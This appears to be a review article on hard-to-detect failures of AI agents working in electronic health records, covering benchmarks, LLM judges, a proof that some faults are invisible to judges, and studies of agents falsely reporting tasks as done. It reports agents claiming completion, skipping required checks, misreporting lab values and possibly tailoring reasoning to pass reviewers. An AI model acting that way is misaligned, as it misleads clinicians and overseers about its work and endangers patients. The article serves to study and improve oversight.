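# Invisible failure modes of agentic AI systems in healthcare, and why they are hard to detect before deployment

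## AI agents in healthcare and how they are checked

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools and acting on the results. In healthcare, those tools mostly belong to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital system that holds patients' data and orders. An agent with access to an EHR can look up a laboratory result, draft a note, book an appointment or order a drug. It can also make mistakes in any of these tasks, and some mistakes leave the final answer, the test score and the hospital's monitoring looking normal. Such a failure is invisible to anyone who has only that evidence, though someone with better evidence might spot it at once.

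An AI agent can act on the text its model produces, while a chatbot only shows it to the user. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives pneumonia as an example. A chatbot can explain how hospitals treat it, but an agent could work out a particular patient's risk scores, check allergies and drug interactions, look up earlier bacterial cultures and queue the antibiotic orders for a physician to sign. A chatbot's mistake does harm only if somebody reads and acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake may already be an order in the record. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) adds that an early error can spread through the later steps before anyone intervenes.

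### Inside the record

Agents reach the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that most commercial EHR vendors support and that lets outside software read data with a GET request and write data with a POST request. Each request is a tool call. The EHR returns a response, and the agent either makes another call or finishes with a final answer for the person who set the task. The full record of one run is its trajectory. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, writes it as

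τ = (g, s₁, …, s_T, a), with s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t),

where g is the task, a is the final answer, and each step s_t consists of the agent's reasoning h_t, its tool call c_t and the response o_t that came back.

Magnesium replacement is a small example of this. Low magnesium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so hospital staff routinely check the level and top it up. A clinician might instruct an agent to read a patient's latest magnesium level, order a replacement dose if it is low, and report what it did. The hospital supplies the details that the clinician would not bother to type: the date and time, the laboratory's code for magnesium, the threshold that counts as low, the drug's code and the dosing rule. Suppose the threshold is 1.7 mg/dL and the dosing rule is 2 grams intravenously for a level between 1.0 and 1.5. A correct run goes as follows.

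1. The agent sends a GET request for the magnesium results under this patient's medical record number.
2. The EHR returns the results, each with a value, a unit and a time. The newest is 1.4 mg/dL, from 6:10 that morning.
3. The agent compares 1.4 with the threshold, concludes that the level is low and takes the 2-gram dose from the rule.
4. It sends a POST request that contains the order: the patient's number, the drug's code, the dose, the unit and the route.
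5. The EHR acknowledges the order.
6. The agent reports that magnesium was 1.4 mg/dL at 6:10 and that it ordered 2 grams intravenously.

Ghafouri wrote a rule-based program to verify runs of this kind, and its requirements reasonably define "correct". The agent must act on the right patient, read the required laboratory result before placing an order, get the dose right, report only values the EHR's responses support, and claim to have submitted only the orders it did submit.

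In some tasks, the agent should not order anything. *ART* (2026), a set of test tasks for medical agents, includes a 67-year-old man whose latest magnesium is 1.8 mg/dL, above the threshold of 1.7. The agent should report the value and not order the drug, and Ghafouri's program also checks whether the agent looked at the result before making that decision. In one of the lookup tasks that Jiang and colleagues use, only a measurement from the last 24 hours counts. If there is none, the agent should answer −1 rather than give an older value.

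### From test score to dashboard

Developers usually first check an agent long before it reaches a hospital, by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right outcomes, and publishing the share it passes. MedAgentBench, which Jiang and colleagues built at Stanford, is the standard example for agents that work in an EHR. Two internal medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories and range from finding a patient's record number to documenting a blood pressure, ordering an overdue test and replacing potassium. The 100 patient profiles come from de-identified Stanford records with shifted dates and invented names, and contain 785,207 entries in total.

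The profiles are stored in a virtual EHR that runs on FHIR, so an agent sends the same kinds of requests it would send to a live system. The agent has nine functions, such as searching laboratory results or creating a medication order, and at most eight rounds per task. In each round it may send a GET request, send a POST request or finish.

A grader, which is a program that compares a test run with a reference answer or an expected final state, then marks the run. Half of the MedAgentBench tasks require only reading. For these, the grader compares the agent's answer with the reference so strictly that a full sentence fails when the task calls for just the number 5.4. The other half require writing, and the grader uses hand-written rules to test the contents of the POST request. The virtual EHR acknowledges an order without saving it, so the grader checks the order the agent sent, not a change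 in the record. Few of the tasks need a drug order. Ghafouri counted three that do, and added 15 more for magnesium and potassium.

Older medical benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice exam questions, which don't require a model to read a patient's record or place orders. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer test environment for EHR agents, names MedAgentBench as the most closely related earlier work. In January 2025, the best model that Jiang and colleagues tested on MedAgentBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, passed 69.67% of the tasks. It passed 85.33% of those that required only reading and 54% of those that required writing. That model is now long outdated, and developers have moved on to harder tests. On the 75 tasks of *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 50.7%. These scores are low partly because the builders removed every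 category in which all the agents passed every task.

Next, a hospital sees the vendor's own validation, which includes accuracy figures, time savings and results from other customers. There is little outside scrutiny of such evidence. Xu and colleagues catalogued 29 agents, including commercial products and research prototypes, and graded the evidence for each from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a randomized or quasi-experimental study of outcomes that matter to patients). They graded twenty agents E0 and nine E1, the tier for simulations, benchmarks and early observation. None met the standard for E2, which requires a prospective study in a clinical workflow. One of the vendors, Cohere Health, reports that it handles more than 12 million prior authorization requests (requests for an insurer's approval before treatment) a year and approves 90% of them automatically. Xu and colleagues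 say that such vendor figures need an independent audit.

The academic literature has a similar gap. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies and found that they relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small panels of experts. The head of one healthcare AI start-up, interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), gives each change first to a close-knit group of dedicated physicians, who try it and send back comments.

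Physicians cannot read thousands of trajectories, so developers and researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model that decides whether another model's run was correct and safe. In Ghafouri's set-up, the judge returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, its confidence, the step where the run went wrong, and the type of error. It bases these on the part of the trajectory that the operators supply, which Ghafouri calls the judge's view. The narrowest view contains the task and the final answer. Wider views add the tool calls, then the EHR's responses, then the agent's reasoning. For the magnesium run, a judge with the narrowest view can read the clinician's instruction and the agent's closing report, but not the laboratory entry.

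If the results so far look good, the hospital may run a pilot in which a person approves what the agent proposes. Xu and colleagues list ten questions for clinicians to settle before starting one. During the pilot, the reviewer checks a draft, such as a note, a billing code, or an order awaiting a signature. A biomedical engineer told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues about an assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators and cuts the work from fifteen minutes per patient to five. A clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect, and decides how much of the record to reopen in those five minutes.

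Once the agent is in regular use, the hospital monitors it through a dashboard, which typically shows the share of tasks completed, the number of software errors and the number of complaints from staff or patients. These figures summarize many runs, and staff have little reason to open a single trajectory until a figure changes or somebody complains. Even so, 87.4% of the 182 hospitals, medical groups and health plans surveyed in Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) rated the ability to audit and trace an agent's actions as very important or critical in choosing a vendor.

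### Use and autonomy in late 2026

Estimates of how many hospitals run AI agents vary widely with who is surveyed. In February, Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* (2026) covered research by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy in which 43% of executives said they were piloting or testing agents and only 3% had any in live workflows. In October, Bettelheim's *Health care's emerging risk* (2026) described a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, in which 28% of organizations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. In November, 52.7% of the operators on Black Book Research's panel reported at least one live agentic workflow.

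A rise over the year is likely, but these numbers cannot measure it because the samples differ, Black Book picked its panel and does not present its figure as a national rate, and Microsoft and Imprivata both sell to this market. People in the field also disagree about what counts as an agent. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that the term is "kind of a buzzword", and others they interviewed would not apply it to most current products. In Imprivata's survey, 72% of respondents said that AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval. Tools introduced this way may have skipped most of the checks above.

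Much of the growth comes through EHR vendors. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* describes a charting tool that drafts notes and queues orders, and another tool that identifies an incidental finding in a chest X-ray report, enters it in the record and schedules the follow-up appointment. More than 85% of Epic's customers use some of its AI, though that figure covers far more than agents. Epic's rival Oracle added automated order creation to its Clinical AI Agent in 2026, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. Clinicians still review, edit and sign the documentation.

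That last arrangement is the normal one. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI between August and December 2025, and nearly all said that current systems need continuous human oversight. One researcher called them "0% autonomous". The reasons were as much legal as technical, since a physician remains liable for what happens to the patient whether or not software advised it. Interviewees saw agents succeed mainly in documentation, prior authorization, billing and scheduling, where mistakes seem to do less harm. But the start-up head warned that even there, patient histories written unread into permanent records would eventually do serious harm. The sample is small and entirely American, was recruited partly by referral, and includes five students. The interviews also predate most of the growth reported in the 2026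 surveys.

In January 2026, Utah waived its prescribing rules so that a chatbot called Doctronic could renew existing prescriptions. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that human doctors were reviewing every order in the first phase and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt in March. The state removed two drugs from the list of those the chatbot could renew and continued the program.

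In October a second company, Nolla Health, began issuing new prescriptions in Utah for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physician review decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it is sent. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month, so clinicians may never read up to 90% of the prescriptions.

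## What makes a failure invisible

In the last stage of Nolla Health's arrangement in Utah, a wrong prescription that falls outside the monthly spot check is invisible to the reviewing physician, but the pharmacist who fills it or the patient may still notice the mistake. Whether a failure is invisible therefore depends on the observer and the observer's view. A failure is a departure from a stated standard of correct work, such as Ghafouri's requirements for the magnesium run. The observer can be a person or a program, and the view is the part of the trajectory and its consequences that the observer can see. A failure is invisible to an observer who does not detect it from that view.

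The standard for what counts as a failure must not depend on whether anyone notices, or else an unnoticed mistake would not count as a mistake. A failure can also be invisible at first and become visible later, as observers see more. A physician who samples prescriptions once a month may find an error in week four that was invisible in week one.

Suppose an agent looks up a patient's magnesium level, gets 1.9 mg/dL, misreports it as 1.4 and orders 2 grams of magnesium. The failure is invisible to the clinician, who reads only the agent's closing report. Before releasing the drug, a pharmacist opens the laboratory results, finds 1.9 and rejects the order. The failure is still invisible to anyone who relies on the hospital's dashboard, if the dashboard counts the task as completed and nobody enters the rejection.

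The patient was not harmed, but Ghafouri grades errors by what could happen if staff carried out the order, so a tenfold magnesium overdose belongs in the highest tier even if somebody stops it. A hospital that tracked only actual harm would conclude that this agent was working well.

### When a faulty run looks the same as a correct one

The idea can be defined exactly for an automated checker. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this for customer-support agents, and Ghafouri applied the definition to agents in an EHR. Let τ₀ be a correct run, τ a copy of it with one fault, and V(τ) what the checker receives about τ. Paired discrimination (Δ) is the rate at which the checker flags faulty runs minus the rate at which it flags the correct runs they came from. Δ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags every run, even though the second also catches every fault.

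Now suppose that the fault leaves the view unchanged, so that V(τ) = V(τ₀), and that the checker's verdict depends only on its input. Write p(v) for the probability that it flags the input v. Then

Δ = p(V(τ)) − p(V(τ₀)),

and since V(τ) = V(τ₀), the two terms are the same number and Δ = 0.

This is an expected value. A language model may give different verdicts when it reads the same text twice, but those differences favor neither run, so they average out.

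If the agent in the magnesium run skipped the laboratory lookup and changed nothing else, it would still order 2 grams and report a level of 1.4 at 6:10. A judge that receives only the task and the report would therefore get exactly the same text as it would after the correct run. If it flags 40% of such reports, it will catch 40% of the runs with a skipped check, which may look like partial success, but it will also flag 40% of the correct runs. A larger model, a better prompt or a panel of ten judges would do no better with the same text. When Mohammadi tested a judge with its randomness switched off, it gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 pairs of this kind.

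An experimenter makes such a run by editing a correct one. A real agent that skipped the lookup might have carried over the 1.4 from an earlier conversation. Its dose is right this time, but it would have ordered the same dose if the level had since risen to 1.9.

Mohammadi limits the argument to judges without tools, retrieval or access to the state of the environment, because a judge that can look things up can check more than the text it receives. But looking things up helps only if the judge checks a place where the fault left a trace. If the agent skipped the lookup, a judge that opens the patient's results and orders after the run still finds a level of 1.4 and an order for 2 grams, exactly as it would after the correct run, but the list of tool calls shows that the lookup was skipped.

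How wide a view must be depends on the fault:

| Fault in the magnesium run | Task and closing report | Tool calls added | EHR's responses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the lookup; report stays the same | Same as the correct run | GET request missing | GET request missing |
| Agent orders 20 grams and reports 2 | Same as the correct run | Order says 20 grams | Order says 20 grams |
| EHR returns 1.9 mg/dL; agent reports 1.4 and orders the drug | Looks like a correct run | Looks like a correct run | Response contradicts report |
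| EHR acknowledges the order but does not save it | Same as the correct run | Same as the correct run | Same as the correct run |

The proof does not quite cover the misreported level in the third row, because this fault changes the closing report. A correct run for this patient would have ended without an order. But the new report matches a correct run for another patient whose level really is 1.4, and the judge has nothing to compare the number with. Δ need not be exactly zero here, because the judge might question an implausible level such as 14, but 1.4 is plausible.

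Even the full trajectory doesn't show the failure in the last row. To detect it, someone has to open the record or notice that the drug never arrived.

### Missing evidence and ignored evidence

A failure is unobservable when the observer cannot see evidence of it, and unnoticed when the observer can see the evidence but ignores or misreads it. To detect an unobservable failure, the observer needs access to the missing evidence. If the evidence is already available, catching the failure requires a better observer or a different way of presenting the same evidence.

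LLM judges can miss a failure even when they have the evidence of it. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of judges that assess web-browsing agents, describes judges that had the trajectory and still got it wrong. One concluded that an agent had bought a box of cereal when it had not completed the purchase. Another passed a run after repeating the agent's mistaken claim that it had applied a search filter. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge stated in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the EHR but still passed the run. More evidence would not have helped in those nine cases, but a simple program that compares the two numbers and fails the run on a mismatch might have caught the error.

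People can also miss a failure in both ways. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes an agent that asks a user to approve an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains. The user approves, and a sensitive document goes to the wrong people. That failure is unobservable to the user, so telling users to read approval messages more carefully would not help. In another scenario, an attacker makes the agent send so many approval requests that the user tires of reading them and approves a harmful one. Adding detail to each message might make this worse.

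The distinction is less clear when evidence is available but takes time to reach. A clinician with five minutes to check a draft may have the whole record one click away. It makes more sense to define the view as only what the clinician opens, since otherwise a hospital could class every failure as observable by adding a link. The practical remedy is to put the decisive value next to the order, or to allow more time for the check.

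*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. Wu describes an overarching pattern in which the error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. The study covers a single system outside healthcare, but it suggests that having many checks does not ensure that people will see failures.

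*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, notes that the decisive event may happen in an earlier tool call while the supervisor sees only the final output. The logs that would reveal it may also belong to another company.

### Where the idea comes from

Accident researchers studied a related problem long before language models. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examined disasters such as Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger. It distinguished active failures, which are front-line errors with an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, which are decisions whose harmful effects stay dormant until local circumstances trigger them. Designers, managers and regulators are the most likely to make such decisions. In one analysis of 387 root causes of events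 at nuclear plants, operators had initiated only about 8%.

Reason compared latent failures to pathogens already in the body. People cannot foresee every trigger, but someone with adequate access to the system and knowledge of it can look for latent failures in advance. Reason also noted that layered defenses stop most errors from doing harm but make the system opaque to the people who run it. A pharmacist who keeps catching an agent's wrong orders protects patients, but may also keep managers from learning how often the agent is wrong.

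*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper on cloud computing, defines a gray failure as one in which at least one application or user finds the system unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. The paper calls this disagreement differential observability and draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In some of them, virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats, the regular signals that show a machine is running, traveled by an internal route that still worked. The detector therefore classed the machines as healthy, and no repair began until a customer complained.

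A hospital dashboard that shows a high completion rate while a pharmacist keeps rejecting orders fits this definition well. The skipped magnesium check doesn't fit because, on the day it happens, the clinician notices no problem and the dashboard shows none, a combination Huang and colleagues would class as no failure. Judging the work against an independent standard of correctness allows the definition of an invisible failure to include the skipped check.

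The formal argument has a precedent in mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s in which programmers plant small defects in software to check whether their tests catch them. Testers distinguish defects that change only a program's internal state from those that also change its output. Mohammadi similarly asks whether a fault in a trajectory changes what a particular judge sees.

In Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues sort agent failures into security and safety failures, and into those that are new with agents and those already known from other AI systems. They don't classify failures by how hard they are to detect, although some entries concern this, such as logs with too little detail to explain a decision and data whose source is lost as it passes between agents. The company's revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), added seven categories.

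The term closest in name to "invisible failure" is "silent hallucination". *"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* (2026), a workshop paper, defines it as a false belief, assumption or intermediate representation that an agent generates internally and acts on without revealing it to the user. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that a patient's kidneys work normally and therefore choose the standard magnesium dose, without mentioning the assumption. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already described hallucinations that appear as actions based on fabricated or misinterpreted information. The workshop paper adds the condition that the user never sees the belief, so a harmful silent hallucination is one kind of failure that is invisible to the user. A judge with access to the agent's recorded reasoning might find the assumption, but only if the agent wrote it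 down.

### Neighboring ideas and their hard cases

Rare failures can be obvious. An agent that crashes once in 10,000 runs leaves an error message each time, while one that skips the laboratory check in every third run may never be noticed. A failure that testing never triggers is harder to classify. If an agent misreads an unusual unit in one run out of 5,000, a benchmark of 300 comparable tasks has about a 94% chance of never triggering the error. The tester has overlooked nothing in the runs that took place, so the failure is rare but not yet invisible. It becomes invisible once it happens in a hospital and nothing the clinician can see reveals it.

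A latent fault may not have caused any failure yet. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry on the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet, gives the example of a hospital that uses several types of infusion pump, which makes programming errors more likely. With an agent, the fault might be a magnesium threshold entered as 1.5 mg/dL instead of 1.7. This has no effect on the agent's output until a patient's level falls between those two numbers. If a result of 1.6 arrives, the agent wrongly reports that the patient needs no magnesium replacement, and the failure is invisible because a checker that takes its threshold from the same settings doesn't flag the error.

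Bryan and colleagues use "hallucination" for incorrect information that an agent presents as fact. Some hallucinations are easy to see, and a pharmacist who reads the name of a nonexistent drug will spot one immediately. An agent can also fail without stating a wrong value, by skipping a required check and still getting the level right. In the kidney example, if the patient's kidneys work normally, the agent relied on nothing false, so it did not hallucinate, even silently. But if the hospital requires a kidney test before the order, the agent still failed, and a clinician who sees only the order cannot tell.

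Drift is a change over time that can be plain to anyone who tracks the right quantity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from Pandey's study of agentic systems in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Whether that is a failure depends on the standard the tool has to meet. Uniform answers do no harm in a tool that looks up laboratory values, but in one that drafts individual care plans, they may mean that different patients get much the same plan. Staff who track only accuracy would not see that failure.

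An agent deceives deliberately only if it creates a false impression for its effect on the observer. Most invisible failures can be explained without deliberate deception. It is harder to tell when an agent reports that it looked up a patient's magnesium level but never did. The agent may have reproduced the usual wording of a closing report, or it may have made the claim to pass review, and a single trajectory will seldom show which. The clinician is misled either way, but the remedies may differ. If reviewers are shown more of the agent's work, an agent that adapts to its checkers could also change what it writes there, for example by adding reasoning that looks sound.

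### Whether "invisible" only means "not yet measured"

In most of the cases above, somebody with the tool calls, the EHR's responses or the patient's record could have found the failure. This lends some support to the view that "invisible" just means "not yet measured". Bajaj separates incidental blindness, where a suitable signal exists but nobody has set up a monitor for it, from structural blindness, where no function of the available signals can distinguish a failing system from a healthy one. Bajaj considers most deployment failures in three of the paper's six classes to be incidental.

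Even Bajaj's example of structural blindness was detectable. A bug in TRL, a software library for training language models, corrupted the calculations while the usual training curves looked normal. No measurement taken during training would have revealed the bug, but a contributor eventually found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

The skeptic is right that these failures are invisible only relative to an observer and a view, which is why the definition requires naming both. But "not yet measured" suggests that more measurement would solve the problem, and the proof shows that more measurement of the same kind would not. If a hospital put another million closing reports through the same judge, Δ for skipped checks would still be zero. The phrase also doesn't fit unnoticed failures, because the judges that acknowledged a contradiction and still passed the run had already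 made the relevant comparison.

Some evidence is also impossible to recover later. In one scenario from Bryan and colleagues, employees sue their employer over rewards that an agent helped allocate, and the employer cannot explain the decisions because the system never logged how it reached them. A hospital sued after an injury could be similarly unable to explain an agent's decisions.

Nobody knows how many failures remain undetected. Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that they were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Collections of known incidents like this one cannot show how many failures remain undetected, because they include only failures that someone found.

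Monitoring a system more widely also has drawbacks. Huang and colleagues thought it infeasible for a cloud provider to measure everything its customers observe, and expected some gap between the two to persist. Huang later presented Panorama, which narrows the gap by having a system's components report what they observe about one another. In healthcare, privacy limits how widely this information can be shared. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error must leave an audit trail, which may contain intimate details about patients. Sharing the full trajectory with more people or programs exposes those details to them too.

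## False reports of completion and correct results reached improperly

A clinician who reads that an agent has completed a task will probably assume that the agent did the work and did it properly. Either assumption can be wrong. In a false success, the agent reports the task as done when the system's state shows it was not. In a corrupt success, the final result is correct, but the agent broke a required procedure to reach it. The table shows the difference for the magnesium run, where "claim" means the agent's statement that it ordered the replacement dose.

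| | Agent kept to the procedure | Agent broke the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | Sound success: the agent reads 1.4 mg/dL and orders 2 grams, and the order is in the record | Corrupt success: the agent skips the lookup and orders 2 grams, which happens to be the right dose |
| Claim is false | False success: the agent reads 1.4 and sends the order, but the EHR does not save it | False success with a broken procedure: the agent skips the lookup, sends no order and reports that it did both |

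A run cannot be both a false success and a corrupt success, because the final result is wrong or missing in the first and correct in the second. If the agent reports that it could not place the order, the run is an honest failure, which is not in the table because the agent did not claim to have completed the task.

Detecting both false and corrupt successes requires checking the record and the tool calls. Skipped lookups don't appear in the record, and an order that the EHR acknowledged and then lost still looks successful in the tool calls.

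### How often agents report unfinished work as done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success on two benchmarks. The larger part of the study uses tau2-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The grade depends only on whether the simulated systems end in the state the task required, not on what the agent told the customer. Advani collected 9,876 published runs from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed 1,730 of these runs, and 616 of the failures were false successes.

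| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. False successes made up about 6% of all runs, and roughly one in ten runs in airline and retail. They accounted for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its recorded reasoning tended to include arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

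Advani labeled the failures by searching each agent's closing message for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that admit failure or hand over the task, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if its message matches only completion phrases, as an honest failure if it matches only admission or handover phrases, and as ambiguous if it matches both kinds or neither. In a sample of 200 failures, human labels agreed with these labels 91.5% of the time.

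The rule does not check whether the action the message reports took place. Suppose an agent issued a refund but did not make the address change the customer also wanted. If it ended with "your refund has been processed", the run would count as a false success even though the sentence is true. The label makes sense for measuring harm to users, because the customer is left with an unfinished task and no warning, but it is less reliable as a count of untrue statements.

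AppWorld is a benchmark of personal-app tasks such as payments, shopping and email. Identifying false reports in it does not require interpreting language, because agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field and test programs check what they changed in the apps. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, and also excluded runs without a status. Of the 1,879 failures that remained, the agents had reported 1,425 (75.8%) as "success". They wrote "success" about 2,000 times in total, so roughly seven in ten of their success reports were false. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are now old.

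Neither benchmark contains a clinical task, and the rates range from 3% to 75.8% depending on the setting. A hospital can't use any of these figures as an estimate for its own agents.

### Why LLM judges miss false successes

Advani also tested whether an LLM judge could find the false successes on tau2-bench, and scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose the judge gives every run a suspicion score s. Then

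AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ P(s(F) = s(T)),

where F is a randomly chosen false success and T is a randomly chosen true success. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Unlike a simple catch rate, AUROC gives no credit for flagging everything.

Five judge models evaluated 295 runs under five sets of instructions, such as working through a checklist or going turn by turn. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some judges also received the task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, but the best of them reached only 0.632. The full trajectory and the specification together contained most of the information needed to recognize the failure, so many of these failures were unnoticed rather than unobservable, in the terms used earlier.

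Advani attributes this to the confident wording of the closing messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judge models rated failed runs with such wording 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than honest failures. But when Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.576 to 0.640 and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse, so wording can't be the whole explanation. The judges are also a generation or more behind current models.

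Much simpler classifiers did better. Advani trained them on how often each word or pair of words occurs in a run and how rare it is elsewhere. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

Phrases in the closing message helped decide the labels, so a classifier could score well by relearning the phrase list. When Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, the score fell by only 0.001. Classifiers trained on everything except the closing message reached 0.924 on a random split of the runs, compared with 0.934 for those trained on the closing message alone.

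These checks make it unlikely that the classifiers only relearned the phrase list, but they could still have relied on recognizing the domain. Telecom supplies 44% of the true successes and only 15 of the 616 false ones. A program that only recognized telecom conversations would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the whole collection, even without the closing message. When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. A hospital that wanted such a detector would probably have to label its own failures first.

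In the headline comparison, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13% when staff review 10% of runs. This exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes, so the fairer comparison is the classifier's AUROC of 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

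On AppWorld, classifiers using the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. The labels here come from the status field and do not depend on wording, so the circularity concern does not apply. But the task was to tell false successes from honest failures, with no true successes included, and a monitor could do that by reading the status field. The judges were asked whether the agent completed its task, and the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge would have given both groups the same score and reached 0.5, so 0.54 is weak evidence of how good the judges were.

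### When somebody else can check

False success is rare in telecom. The simulated phone customer can check whether the connection works, whereas only the agent can change an airline booking or a retail order. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The phrase lists may also miss some telecom cases because they focus on refunds, bookings and orders. But even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in the other two domains.

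*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a case that fits the hypothesis. In a telecom run with no simulated customer, the agent declared the task done at a measured speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. One run proves little, and a proper test would repeat the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result. In a hospital, a nurse waiting for the magnesium may provide that check, but there may be no one checking that a follow-up appointment six months away was booked.

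Wang and colleagues also found that some of the newest models make the opposite mistake and report finished work as unfinished. They told agents on tau2-bench to end each message with a tag for the stage of the task, and compared the tags with the real state. When they ignored a formatting problem, GPT-6 Astra's tags were correct at every checkpoint in the middle of telecom tasks but only 48.1% of the time after the work was complete. All of its wrong tags at that point named an earlier stage, as did those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. For a customer waiting for a refund, underreporting is safer than a false report of success, but an agent that treats a completed drug order as outstanding may place it twice.

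Other recent tests also find many false claims of completion. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents operate robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. A fresh judge given only the final images the agent had already seen recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents had often already seen evidence of the failure. Telling the agent when an individual action had failed reduced false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed runs. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, found lower rates of 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% for three agents.

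Chart review may be closer to the tasks in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which required agents to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete reviews ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A physician reading an agent's summary of a patient's history would also have difficulty telling whether the agent had opened every note.

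### What counts as done in a patient record

To detect a false success, a checker needs an exact definition of "done". *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines it through a postcondition C(S′), where S′ is the state of the system after the action. The postcondition equals 1 only if every expected effect appears in that state. For the magnesium order, it could be

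C(S′) = [order exists] ∧ [right patient] ∧ [drug is magnesium] ∧ [dose is 2 g] ∧ [route is intravenous].

A checker that tests only whether an order exists would also accept an order for 20 grams. Someone who knows the task has to write these conditions, because software cannot infer them from the tool call.

In healthcare, an order is only one step toward treatment. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of agents that search patient charts, points out that a medication request in FHIR does not establish that anybody gave the drug. The statement "magnesium replaced" could therefore be false even if the order meets every condition above. The agent can truthfully report that it placed the order, but it needs the administration record to report that the patient received the drug.

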